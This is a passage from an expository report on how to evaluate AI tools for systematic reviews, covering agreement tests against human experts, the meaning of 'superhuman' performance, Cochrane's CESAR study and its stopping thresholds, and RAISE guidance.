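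The definition of agreement matters here too. In *Large trials vs meta-analysis of smaller trials*, the number of disagreements doubled when the researchers used fixed-effect instead of random-effects calculations. They found a plausible explanation for ten of the 15 disagreements under random effects, such as a different baseline risk among patients in the smaller trials. They judged another two to be clinically unimportant.

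More recent evidence is more favourable. Kastrati, Raeisi-Dehkordi and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, studied 82 trials with more than 10,000 participants each, most of them on heart disease. On average, their results matched those of the smaller trials in the same meta-analyses (ratio of odds ratios 1.00, 0.97 to 1.04). But smaller trials published before the very large ones showed slightly larger benefits (ratio 1.05, 1.01 to 1.10). If the early trials of a drug suggested an odds ratio of 0.80, the very large trial would typically find about 0.84. Any review of the early trials would overstate the benefit too, however carefully people or machines conducted it.

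To test an AI this way, researchers need large trials that reported after the model's training cutoff. The AI reviews only the earlier studies. The researchers then divide the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

z = (log of the review's estimate − log of the trial's estimate) / √(review's standard error² + trial's standard error²)

A z value beyond 1.96 in either direction means that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Suppose a trial of the invented drug finds a relative risk of 0.95 (0.88 to 1.03). The AI's estimate is compatible with that result (z = −0.75), and so are all five human estimates, even A's 0.82 (z = −1.74). If the researchers compared statistical significance instead, the trial would appear to confirm the AI and reviews C, D and E, and contradict A and B. A single trial can't distinguish these six reviews, so the researchers would have to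 repeat the test on many questions and score human reviews on the same ones. But many questions never get a large trial, and doctors who need an answer now can't wait for one.

### When all the human reviews share a mistake

Now suppose the abstract of the drug's largest trial swaps the two groups, and all five human teams copied their numbers from it. Those numbers give a relative risk of 0.80, but the registry has the correct result, 1.25. If the trial has 40% of the weight in the AI's fixed-effect analysis, using the correct numbers raises the AI's pooled estimate from 0.90 to 1.08. The relative risk in a later trial is 1.06 (0.98 to 1.15).

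| Test | AI repeats the mistake: 0.90 | AI uses the correct numbers: 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction as a published review | Passes | Fails |
| Distance from the five human reviews | Passes, at 6% | Fails, at 20% |
| Range of 48 analyses of the human teams' data | Passes | Fails |
| Compatible with the later trial | Fails | Passes |

The first three tests mark the AI down for reaching the correct conclusion. Running more analyses doesn't help, because all 48 use the reversed numbers unless someone extracts the data again. Only the later trial favours the correct review, and it may not be available for years.

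When an AI's estimate falls outside the human range, the organizers can find out faster by comparing the reviews trial by trial and looking for the entry that accounts for most of the gap. Here that entry would be the one for the largest trial, and the trial's registry record would show which reviews had it right. The same comparison is worth making when the AI agrees with everyone, at least for the trials with the most weight, because an AI that had copied from the abstract would also have agreed.

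## What "superhuman" could mean for evidence synthesis

If an AI system correctly reads a trial that every human team misread, it has done better than people, but a comparison with those teams' reviews would score it as worse. Researchers therefore have to decide what "superhuman" means before they can test for it. It is much easier to establish that a system works faster than people than that it does the work better. According to the first abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, a task that would normally take about 12 work-years.

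### The usual argument, premise by premise

The argument from a test score to a superhuman reviewer usually goes like this:

1. The system scored higher than the people did.
2. The score measures correctness.
3. The people represent expert practice.
4. Therefore the system is better than experts at systematic reviews.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined similar claims about language understanding and concluded that they were not adequately grounded. At the time, the best systems outscored people on 6 of the 10 tasks in SuperGLUE, a well-known set of language tests. Those systems are long obsolete, but most of the flaws the paper identified were in the tests and the human comparisons, so they can recur with any model.

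The first premise requires a like-for-like comparison. On almost all SuperGLUE tasks, systems answered every question, while people answered only a sample (3% of the questions for one task). The human score was usually a majority vote among several people, but for one task it was an average of individual scores. A majority vote is often more accurate than the individual voters, so the choice between a vote and an average can by itself determine whether the system or the people score higher. In evidence synthesis, the fair comparison is usually with a pair of reviewers after they have discussed their differences.

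*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that "superhuman" on a benchmark means above the average human accuracy. A model can meet that standard and still score below most of the people it is compared with. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) give the example of an exam on which a model scores 70 and three people score 80, 80 and 20, an average of 60.

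The second premise fails when the reference answers are wrong. In one SuperGLUE item, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the passage, but the reference answer is that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system can be marked right by learning patterns in the reference answers that have nothing to do with the passage. Declerck and colleagues cite models that did surprisingly well at judging whether a second sentence follows from a first without seeing the first. Published reviews also contain errors, and items that call for judgement may have no correct answer to score against.

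The third premise depends on who the people were and how hard they tried. The human score for one SuperGLUE reading task came from online workers paid an average of $3.60 an hour. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (Wei et al., 2025) reviewed 113 human comparison groups in AI evaluations and found shortcomings in how they were set up. The otto-SR study compared its system with graduate-level researchers, who may be less accurate than an experienced review team.

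Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is broader than what was tested. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that more abstract inferences from benchmark scores need stronger supporting conditions. The human comparison for otto-SR covered only screening and extraction, so it could support the claim that otto-SR did those two tasks more accurately than graduate-level researchers on the reviews tested, but not a claim about systematic reviewing as a whole. However, Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that their critique does not show that people are still better.

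### Six possible meanings

| Meaning | The claim | What a test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | The system matches a fixed set of answers more often than experts do | A finished review |
| Fewer errors | A blinded adjudicator who checks every answer finds fewer errors in the system's work | The source documents and a lot of the adjudicator's time |
| Interchangeability | The system disagrees with an expert no more often than a second expert would | Independent answers from several experts |
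| Winning disagreements | Where the system and an expert differ, a blinded adjudicator sides with the system more often | The source documents, for the disagreements only |
| Predicting later evidence | The system's estimates are closer to the results of later trials | Many questions on which a large trial has since reported |
| Range of answers | The system reports more of the defensible answers, without adding indefensible ones | A list of defensible answers |

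Interchangeability is a claim to be as good as an expert, so it is "superhuman" only in combination with something else, such as speed.

Checking who is right when the AI and the expert disagree shows which makes fewer errors, and takes less work than checking every item. It overstates the accuracy of both because it misses the errors they share, but those errors don't affect the difference between them. In the simplest breakdown of the study by Gartlehner and colleagues, only the AI-assisted answer was wrong on 9.0% of items and only the human answer was wrong on 11.0%. The AI-assisted method therefore won 55% of the disagreements in which exactly one answer was right. A win rate should be reported with the number of disagreements, because a system that differs from an expert on 10 items in 10,000 and wins nine of them has a 90% win rate but has made only eight fewer errors.

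### The interchangeability test

In medical imaging, researchers often have to evaluate a new type of scan without knowing the true diagnosis. Zanchi, Richard and colleagues (2020), in *MRI of non-specific low back pain and/or lumbar radiculopathy*, had three radiologists read spine scans from 50 patients, once with the standard set of images and once with a shorter set. They compared how often two radiologists agreed when both used the standard set with how often they agreed when one used the shorter set. For bone marrow abnormalities, the figures were 91.7% and 90.7%, so using the shorter set added one percentage point of disagreement. They had decided to accept an increase of less than 5 points, and every finding they examined stayed within that limit.

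The same test works for an AI system in place of the new scan:

index = rate at which the AI and an expert disagree − rate at which two experts disagree

In a hypothetical example, three experts and an AI each judge whether 100 trials have a low risk of bias from missing data, answering yes or no. For each trial, we can compare the three experts' answers with one another in three pairs, and the AI's answer with each expert's.

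| Experts' answers | AI's answer | Trials | Disagreements between experts | Disagreements between AI and experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | The same | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Unanimous | The opposite | 18 | 0 | 54 |
| Two against one | With the majority | 33 | 66 | 33 |
| Two against one | With the minority | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | | 100 | 80 of 300 (26.7%) | 101 of 300 (33.7%) |

The index is 33.7 − 26.7 = 7.0 points. Researchers can use a bootstrap to get a confidence interval. They draw 100 trials at random from the original 100, returning each one before the next draw, so some trials appear several times and others not at all. They then recalculate the index and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval, which here runs from about −2 to 16 points.

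The AI passes only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin, so it fails with a margin of 5 points. But the interval includes zero, so the AI may agree with experts as well as they agree with one another. Finding out would require a larger test. Even if the observed index were exactly zero, it would take about 325 trials to bring the upper end below 5 points. The margin is also a judgement. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of hip X-rays in children, the researchers agreed among themselves on a margin of 3 degrees.

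The test can give badly misleading results for screening. In the earlier example, two screeners each kept 20 of 1,000 records and disagreed on 20. A program that rejects every record also disagrees with each of them on 20, so its index is zero and it appears interchangeable with an expert, even though it finds no relevant studies.

Recent models seem to match people on some similar tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared 13 models with three doctoral students on yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The models and students received the same written rules, and the students did not discuss difficult cases. The recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most on the texts that also divided the students. Clarifying a vague set of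 rules increased both kinds of agreement.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a person differ, the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or both answers may be defensible. The interchangeability test can't tell these cases apart. In the invented example, the AI contradicted a unanimous panel on 18 trials, and the index is the same whether the AI was right or wrong on all 18.

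### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues designed a related test for deciding whether an AI can replace human annotators, the people who label data. It requires at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one expert. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining experts who gave the same answer as the AI, and the share who gave the same answer as the expert left out.
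2. Give a point to whichever of the two has the higher share. If they tie, both get a point. The AI's average is its "advantage probability" over that expert, and the expert's average is calculated in the same way.
3. Choose an allowance, ε (epsilon), for the AI being cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for online workers.
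4. Use a paired t-test, a standard test for differences between matched results, to check whether the AI's average is significantly higher than the expert's average minus ε.
5. Repeat this for every expert, with stricter significance thresholds to allow for the number of tests. Calderon and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure.
6. Calculate the share of experts whom the AI beats. If this "winning rate" is at least 0.5, the AI passes.

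Now apply this to the same 100 trials. On the 18 where the AI contradicted everyone, each expert matched the others better than the AI did. On the 33 where the AI joined a majority, it did better than the dissenting expert. Suppose the dissenter was expert A on 15 of these trials, B on 12 and C on 6. All other comparisons are ties. With ε at 0.2, the results are:

| Expert left out | AI's average | Expert's average | p value | Threshold | AI wins? |
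|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.002 | 0.009 | Yes |
| B | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.006 | 0.018 | Yes |
| C | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.048 | 0.027 | No |

The AI's winning rate is 0.67, so it passes, although all three experts matched their colleagues better than it did. Without the allowance, ε, it would beat none of them and fail. The same answers failed the interchangeability test with a margin of 5 points. Passing the alternative annotator test therefore means an AI is good enough to be worth its lower cost. For claims that an AI outperforms people, Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε to zero and scoring everyone against known correct answers.

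They also warn that researchers could make an AI look good by choosing weak annotators. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor test that deals with part of this problem. For each item, the test draws three human answers at random, replaces one with the AI's, and measures whether the group's agreement falls. The AI may increase the existing level of disagreement by at most 10%, so the margin is narrow where people mostly agree. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Even with the best instructions for each model, only 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed, though Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets.

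One of those datasets consists of images with known correct labels. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer. But the margin widens as human agreement falls, and in simulations a model that answered at random began to pass once agreement was below 0.1 on a scale similar to kappa. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. The four experienced RoB 2 raters had an agreement of 0.16 on overall ratings, so their answers would be a poor basis for deciding whether an AI could replace one of them.

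### The majority paradox

Suppose 60% of experts think that 15% missing data puts a certain trial at high risk of bias, and 40% disagree. Two experts picked at random agree if both are in the majority or both in the minority:

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

When experts split 60–40, a machine that always gives the majority's answer disagrees with a random expert 40% of the time, while two random experts disagree with each other 48% of the time. The machine's interchangeability index is 40 − 48 = −8 points, so it appears to do better than an expert even though it has no more information about the trial. The effect is largest when three-quarters of experts are on one side.

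| Split among experts | Two random experts agree | Majority machine agrees with a random expert | Apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60/40 | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| 75/25 | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 90/10 | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 100/0 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Calderon and colleagues prove that the best strategy in their test is to always give the majority's answer, which yields an advantage probability of 1. For numerical answers, the best strategy is to give the average.

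The same thing happens in interchangeability tests for numbers. *A formal validation of a deep learning-based automated workflow*, a study of AI measurements from heart ultrasound, used this coefficient:

(average squared difference between AI and expert − average squared difference between experts) / (half the average squared difference between experts)

A coefficient of zero means that the AI differs from experts as much as they differ from one another, and a negative coefficient means that it differs less. In the invented example of five human reviews of a drug, the AI's relative risk of 0.90 is almost exactly the average of the human estimates. Its coefficient, calculated on the log scale, is −1.2, the lowest possible value with five reviews.

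A machine that gives the experts' majority answer scores highly, but whether it is more accurate than an individual expert depends on the item. When experts are copying a number from the trial and make unrelated errors, the majority is right more often than any one of them, so matching it makes the machine more accurate. When experts are applying different conventions, matching the majority only makes the machine more typical. A machine could even score well without reading the trial, by always answering "some concerns" on items where most experts usually choose that rating.

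Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond correlation* how disputed items can hide a machine's weaknesses. They used a dataset in which five people had labelled how the sentences in each pair relate. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

| Items | Agreement among people | Agreement between the machine and the human majority |
|---|---|---|
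| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58% of items) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Most disputed (16% of items) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The machine did clearly worse on the items where people all agreed, but its results on the items where they hardly agreed at all offset this, so overall it seems to match people. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much people agree. In the example of 100 trials, the AI agreed with the majority on 33 of the 40 disputed trials but disagreed with the panel on 18 of the 60 undisputed ones. An adjudicator should check those 18 first, because they contain either the AI's worst mistakes or the panel's.

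Another remedy is a two-sided test. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces a person with a model and requires that the group's agreement neither rise nor fall much. A machine that always gives the majority answer can fail by raising agreement too much. A machine that makes fewer errors than people can fail the same way, so the test is suitable only where experts can legitimately disagree.

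### Three hard cases

An AI system would be repeatable but biased if it always picked the largest benefit when a trial reported several eligible results. For Trial B in the walking example, it would enter −7 every time. If experts chose equally often among the three pain scales, two experts would disagree two-thirds of the time, and so would the AI and an expert, so the interchangeability index would be zero. If the protocol specified only "pain", an adjudicator couldn't call −7 an error either. Yet the AI's pooled estimates would be too favourable across reviews, whereas the experts' choices would partly cancel out.

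When experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, any answer, even a coin flip, will match a randomly chosen expert half the time. If the answer is scored against a single expert's, the score depends on which expert was used. Having an adjudicator choose the correct answer only adds another opinion.

**"Superhuman" could mean being right when a unanimous panel is wrong.** In the drug example, all five teams copied the swapped numbers, while the AI used the registry's. An interchangeability test would give the AI the maximum penalty for this item, because it disagrees with every expert and the experts all agree. A blinded adjudicator would side with the AI, but only after opening the registry record. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and models is a problem for every test that relies on human answers.

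| Meaning | Always picks the largest benefit | Evenly split panel | Right against a unanimous panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score | Depends on the reference team's choices | Decided by luck | Counts as wrong |
| Fewer errors | Bias goes unnoticed | No error either way | Counts as right |
| Interchangeability | Bias goes unnoticed | Any answer does equally well | Counts as wrong |
| Winning disagreements | Bias goes unnoticed | Depends on the adjudicator | Counts as right |
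| Predicting later evidence | Bias shows up over many questions | May show which convention works better | Counts as right, perhaps years later |
| Range of answers | Fails, because it gives only one extreme | Giving both answers is best | Depends on whether the list comes from the panel or the sources |

### Matching the meaning to the task

In terms of errors, a system is "superhuman" if it makes fewer than experienced reviewers on the same items, as judged by blinded adjudication. Adjudicating only the items where they disagree is enough to compare the two, but checking every item also shows how many errors remain. Researchers should report major errors separately, because a system could make fewer errors overall just by avoiding harmless ones. A higher score on a fixed reference is a weak substitute for adjudication, because the reference also contains errors.

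Claiming that an AI is more correct than experts on judgement items makes little sense unless outside evidence favours one answer. A reasonable goal is for the AI to be interchangeable with an expert, provided that researchers report disputed and undisputed items separately and check for consistent bias in one direction. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) face a similar limit in *TASTE*, which covers judgements of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers' estimated agreement there is 77%, and the best model scored 60%.

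An AI could still do better than an individual expert by reporting the range of defensible answers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when items have several correct ratings, the way researchers handle those ratings can change which AI system they select as best. Trial B has three defensible answers: −1, −4 and −7. A system that reports −4, −7 and +4 has found two of them and added one error. The number of errors matters as well as the number of defensible answers found, because a system could find them all by listing every number in the article.

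Later evidence is the strongest test of a review's conclusion because it doesn't depend on other reviewers' opinions. Calderon and colleagues cite a study in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience experiments with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for human experts. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, researchers judged AI and human readers against 39 months of later outcomes. They first tested whether the AI was at most 5 points worse. Only if it passed did they plan to test whether it was better. Researchers could apply the same two steps to AI and human reviews.

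Better prediction doesn't always mean better reviewing. Early trials tend to show slightly larger benefits than very large later ones, so a system could predict the later results better than careful reviewers by shrinking every estimate a little, even if it had read the trials no better than they had. This adjustment would help a doctor who wants to know what a drug will do, as long as the review reported it. AI systems may be most likely to surpass human teams at showing how much a conclusion depends on the choice of analysis, because they can extract all the eligible results and run every listed analysis, which few teams have time to do.

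## Testing AI inside live reviews, and where to set the pass mark

Whatever standard researchers choose, they have to apply it to a particular model, and developers often replace that model before the results appear. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues used three successive versions of Claude during their 2025 extraction study. Test data also become less useful over time, because later models may train on the published answers. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper. Another student's 68%, earned without seeing it, may be a better sign of medical knowledge.

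Reviewers already use these tools without knowing how good they are. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers, in which 89% had used an automation tool and many had abandoned one. The biggest barrier was a lack of knowledge about how well a given tool performed, rather than poor accuracy.

### How CESAR works

Gartlehner argues in *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?* that conventional evaluations of AI may be out of date before anyone uses them. The study, CESAR (short for Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods), tests AI tools while author teams update real Cochrane reviews. Its design comes from the adaptive platform trials of the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared several treatments with one shared control group, dropped those that failed and added new ones without restarting.

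Gartlehner's April 2026 slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* (CESAR), describe a plan to include 10 to 15 review updates over six to eight months. The researchers assign the tools by block randomization, so that each is allocated about equally often. The tasks are abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. For each task, the researchers compare both AI-assisted and fully automated work with the same human-only process. Two trained researchers independently complete each step of that process, according to the published protocol, *Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026). CESAR leaves out risk-of-bias assessment, the task on which human reviewers disagree most.

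A human-only group can be hard to arrange. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, an earlier randomized study inside two live reviews, was meant to include fully manual assessment, but neither review's leader wanted it, so the researchers compared two AI-assisted procedures instead. A shared control group reduces the human-only work needed, but a tool that joins CESAR late should be compared mainly with human work on the same reviews, because the earlier reviews may have been easier.

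Cochrane received 48 proposals from developers and chose two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with five more in reserve. It excluded tools that carry out several tasks without human oversight, so CESAR will provide little evidence about systems that run a whole review unattended. Gartlehner, whose two affiliations on the slides include RTI International, declares that RTI invested in Nested Knowledge in 2024 but reports no personal financial relationship with either tool.

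Besides accuracy, the researchers will measure usability and the total time from starting a task to having a verified output. They will also run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether sensitivity changes. Ten runs are enough to expose a fair amount of randomness. If a tool has a 90% chance of keeping a certain eligible record on each run, there is a 65% chance that the ten runs will not all agree. But same-day runs can't show how results would change if the developer changed the underlying model a month later.

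CESAR classes errors as major, moderate or inconsequential by their likely effect on a review's conclusions, much as the planned study of Claude Sonnet 4.6 does. The researchers also plan to measure how the errors affect the meta-analyses and certainty ratings. Gartlehner calls this the first study that aims to quantify how AI errors affect a review's findings. Xu and colleagues had already done something similar for human errors.

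The planned analysis is descriptive, and the reviews are a convenience sample, chosen because they were available rather than at random. Two tools will share 10 to 15 updates, so each will have only five to eight. Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-2026, and in September it still expected findings later in the year (Cochrane, 2026). It does not appear to have published any findings by early December.

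### When CESAR drops a tool

Each measure of accuracy has two limits, and a tool that fails either one is dropped from the study. The "futility boundary" is a minimum for the observed result. The "non-inferiority margin" is a more ambitious target, and a tool fails it only if the optimistic end of its 95% confidence interval falls short. The limits for data extraction changed between Gartlehner's April slides and *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026), published in June.

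| Measure | Futility boundary: stop if the result is | Non-inferiority margin: stop if the confidence limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Screening sensitivity | Below 80% | Below 95% |
| Specificity, full-text screening only | Below 50% | Below 60% |
| Extraction sensitivity, April | Below 90% | Below 98% |
| Extraction sensitivity, June | Below 92% | Below 97% |
| Major errors in extraction, April | Above 3% | Above 2.5% |
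| Major errors in extraction, June | Above 3% | Above 2% |

The usability limits stayed at 57 and 75 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. The abstract of the published protocol describes the same three tasks and adaptive design as the April preprint but gives no thresholds.

The sensitivity limits come from a survey of what people expect of AI in evidence synthesis. Three-quarters of users expected sensitivity above the futility boundary, and three-quarters expected it below the non-inferiority margin. The April limits for major errors seem to come from the 2025 extraction study, in which the AI-assisted method had a major error rate of exactly 2.5%. The usability limits come from a handbook. Flemyng says the thresholds also drew on expert advice and on RAISE, the guidance for responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis.

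The rules are lenient when there is little data. Suppose a tool screens for a review with 20 eligible studies. If it finds 17, its sensitivity is 85%, with a confidence interval from 62% to 97%, and it stays in. If it finds 16, its sensitivity is exactly 80%, but the interval ends at 94% and the tool is out. A tool that really finds 90% of eligible studies would find at least 17 about 87% of the time, and one that finds only 75% would still do so 23% of the time. Combining several reviews would distinguish these tools more reliably, but updates may add few new studies. Staying in CESAR therefore means that a tool has not been shown to miss the target, which is much weaker than showing that it meets it.

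The table also has no minimum specificity for abstract screening. A tool that kept every abstract would pass with perfect sensitivity but save no work. CESAR's measures of time and of the share of records kept would reveal this, but neither has a stopping rule.

For major errors, both versions of the table apply the second limit to the upper end of the confidence interval. The upper end is the optimistic one for sensitivity, where higher is better, but it is the pessimistic one for an error rate. Read literally, the rule requires a tool to show that its major error rate is below the limit, which is far stricter than the accompanying explanation implies.

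### The same rules applied to people

Human reviewers would fail several of these tests. In the crowdsourcing trial on Cochrane's platform, a single screener had a sensitivity of 86.6% (confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%). That clears the 80% minimum, but CESAR would drop a tool with the same result because its whole confidence interval is below 95%. A pair of screeners had a sensitivity of 97.5% and would pass.

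For extraction, the human-only arm of the 2025 study had a sensitivity of 86.5%, below both the April minimum of 90% and the June minimum of 92%. But this comparison depends on how sensitivity is defined. The same arm missed data on 6.5% of all items, so if every item counts, it captured 93.5% and meets both minimums. The 86.5% figure must exclude items with nothing to extract, count some wrong entries as misses, or both. CESAR could be using a third definition.

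The definition matters less for the more ambitious target of 97%. Even at 93.5%, the confidence interval reaches only about 94% if all 9,341 items are treated as unrelated. Related errors within trials would widen the interval, but they would have to be strongly correlated for it to reach 97%.

The result for major errors is less clear. The human-only rate of 2.7% clears the 3% minimum, and its interval is roughly 2.4% to 3.0% on the same assumption. Under the April target of 2.5%, the human reviewers fail if the upper end of the interval counts and pass if the lower end does. Under the June target of 2%, they fail either way.

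The AI-assisted method does hardly any better under CESAR's rules, which would have stopped it even though it made fewer errors than the people whose work it was meant to replace. It missed 5.5% of items, so it captured 94.5% by the more generous definition, and the interval around that figure also ends below 97%. Its major error rate was 2.5%, with an interval from about 2.2% to 2.8%, which also misses the June target.

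The choice of reference standard could change all these results. Gartlehner's slides list sensitivity without specifying whose answers count as correct. If the reference is the human-only team's agreed answers, that team scores 100% by definition. Even a perfect tool is marked down where the reference is wrong, so a target of 97% makes sense only if the reference is wrong on fewer than 3% of items. The 2025 study used blinded adjudicators, so its figures are comparable with CESAR's only if CESAR checks disputed answers in a similar way.

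### Three kinds of pass mark

CESAR uses the term "non-inferiority margin" in an unusual way. In a clinical trial, a non-inferiority margin is the largest amount by which a new treatment may be worse than the existing one. CESAR has a human-only group, but its stopping rules compare each tool with a fixed number rather than with that group.

A fixed pass mark protects readers from poor human work as well as poor AI. If a screening tool misses a third of the eligible studies, the review is incomplete, even if a tired reviewer would have missed as many. A team can also apply a fixed mark to a published evaluation without organizing a human comparison. However, the right mark is hard to choose. A survey can establish what users expect, but not what level of performance is safe or achievable. On some tasks, the review authors surveyed by Hanegraaf and colleagues expected much higher agreement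 than independent teams usually reach.

The alternative is to test for true non-inferiority, meaning that the tool is at most slightly worse than people on the same items. This comparison fits the review team's decision, because people will do the work if the tool doesn't. AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026) reports a related argument from Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, that the field already tolerates some error when people do everything. Shi would judge an AI-assisted review mainly by whether its process is credible, transparent and well documented. Good documentation helps others find mistakes, but it can't replace measuring how many there are, because a team can carefully document a search that missed half the trials.

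The comparative test gives the opposite result from CESAR's rules when applied to the 2025 study. The AI-assisted method was two points more accurate than the human-only one. With the simplest breakdown of their disagreements, the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 3 points in favour of the AI-assisted method. Tripling its width to allow for related items would extend it only to about 0.7 points in favour of the human-only method. The AI-assisted method would therefore pass if the margin were set at 2 points, or even 1.

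A weak human group would still set a low pass mark. The standard can also slip if each new tool is compared with the last one instead of with people. If each tool is allowed to be 2 percentage points less accurate than the last, five generations could take accuracy from 89% to 79% without any tool failing.

A third kind of pass mark depends on whether the tool's errors change the review's results or conclusions, regardless of how many errors there are. This is closest to what doctors and patients care about. A tool can pass despite harmless rounding, but not if it enters a standard error as a standard deviation. Gartlehner notes that many people already consider AI acceptable as long as it does not affect a review's findings, though nobody has measured how often it does.

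Changed conclusions are too rare for a small test to measure their rate well. When Xu and colleagues corrected the human errors in published meta-analyses, statistical significance changed in 3.4% of them. At that rate, two studies of 15 meta-analyses each would be expected to find about one change between them. If CESAR found no changes in 15, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. To show that a tool changes significance less often than human errors do, researchers would need more than 100 meta-analyses without a single change. A tool can also pass by luck if it misses several trials but the remaining ones all agree, and it might then miss a trial that would change the conclusion of the next review.

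Comparing the AI's major errors with those of an experienced pair of human reviewers is the most defensible main test for deciding whether it should replace human work. A fixed minimum is still useful as a safeguard in case the human group is weak. The effect on a review's conclusions works better for deciding which errors are major than as a separate pass mark, at least until researchers have data from many more reviews. CESAR should produce most of the data needed to compare AI with people, although its stopping rules don't use that comparison.

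### RAISE on evaluating a tool

The three RAISE papers cover recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them. Thomas and Hair stress that the field has no consensus on how well a tool must perform, or on how confident reviewers must be that it does. Flemyng advises teams to set their own thresholds before they see any results.

The second paper recommends that evaluators use data from the setting where the tool will work and measures that suit the task. Testing a search tool requires a set of known relevant records for it to find, while testing a screening tool requires checked decisions that cover the full range of topics it will be used on. Extraction tools are harder to evaluate because their performance is likely to vary across kinds of items. If a product does both screening and extraction, each function needs its own evaluation.

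These requirements apply to software companies and also to review teams that write their own screening instructions for a chatbot. The second paper says, in a passage that Cochrane reproduces, that "writing prompts for a language model is building an AI tool", so such a team counts as a developer. Another team's good results with the same model don't show that this team's instructions work.

RAISE also separates validation from verification. Validation means testing whether a tool performs well enough for this review, for instance by having people do part of the same screening and comparing the results. If the tool passes, the team can rely on its other outputs. Verification means a person checks the outputs, typically all of them. According to Thomas and Hair, screening, extraction and quality assessment call for validation, while drafting text or translating a search query calls for verification.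 Flemyng is more flexible and says that any tool based on a large language model needs one or the other. The third paper gives "comparable to human performance" as its example of adequate performance, so it leans towards a pass mark based on comparison with people.

A single review often has too few eligible records to show with much certainty how well an AI tool screens. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, 20 of them eligible, and two people also screen a random 200. They should find about 4 eligible records. If the tool kept all 4, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, but the 95% confidence interval would start at 40%. Even if people screened all 1,000 records and the tool had kept all 20 eligible ones, the interval would start at 83%. To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, the tool would have to keep 72 eligible records out of 72, and at this rate people would have to double-check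 about 3,600 records to find that many.

Extraction is easier to validate than screening because one trial can supply dozens of items, though related errors make those items less informative than the same number of independent ones. For screening, a team with a small review needs evidence from similar reviews as well as its own. This is a strong reason to run studies like CESAR, which can combine results from many teams.

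Farhad Shokraneh, a systematic review researcher, complains in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that the guidance tells people what to do but not how. Reviewers would benefit from more detail on sample size, for example. In the same article, Flemyng says there is not enough evidence for a general roll-out of any of these tools.

### The National Academies update

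More formal rules may come from the United States. In 2011, the National Academies published standards for systematic reviews that compare treatments, and a committee is now updating them with funding from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. The project page for *Finding What Works in Health Care* lists the appropriate use and human oversight of AI among the topics to address. The committee must also propose a way to revise the standards, including any on AI, as methods advance.

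Thomas and Hair presented RAISE to the committee in April 2026. Four days later, Gartlehner presented CESAR at a National Academies webinar where the developers of both tools also spoke. Thomas and Hair recommended that the updated standards require reviewers to demonstrate that AI will not compromise a review's rigour and to report fully how they used it, but did not propose a numerical threshold. As of early December 2026, the National Academies does not appear to have published the updated standards.

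## What oversight automated synthesis needs

Until the National Academies publishes its standards, the main rules on AI in systematic reviews come from four organizations that produce such reviews: Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under their joint position statement (Flemyng et al., 2025), authors may use AI as long as they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

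### The 2025 joint position

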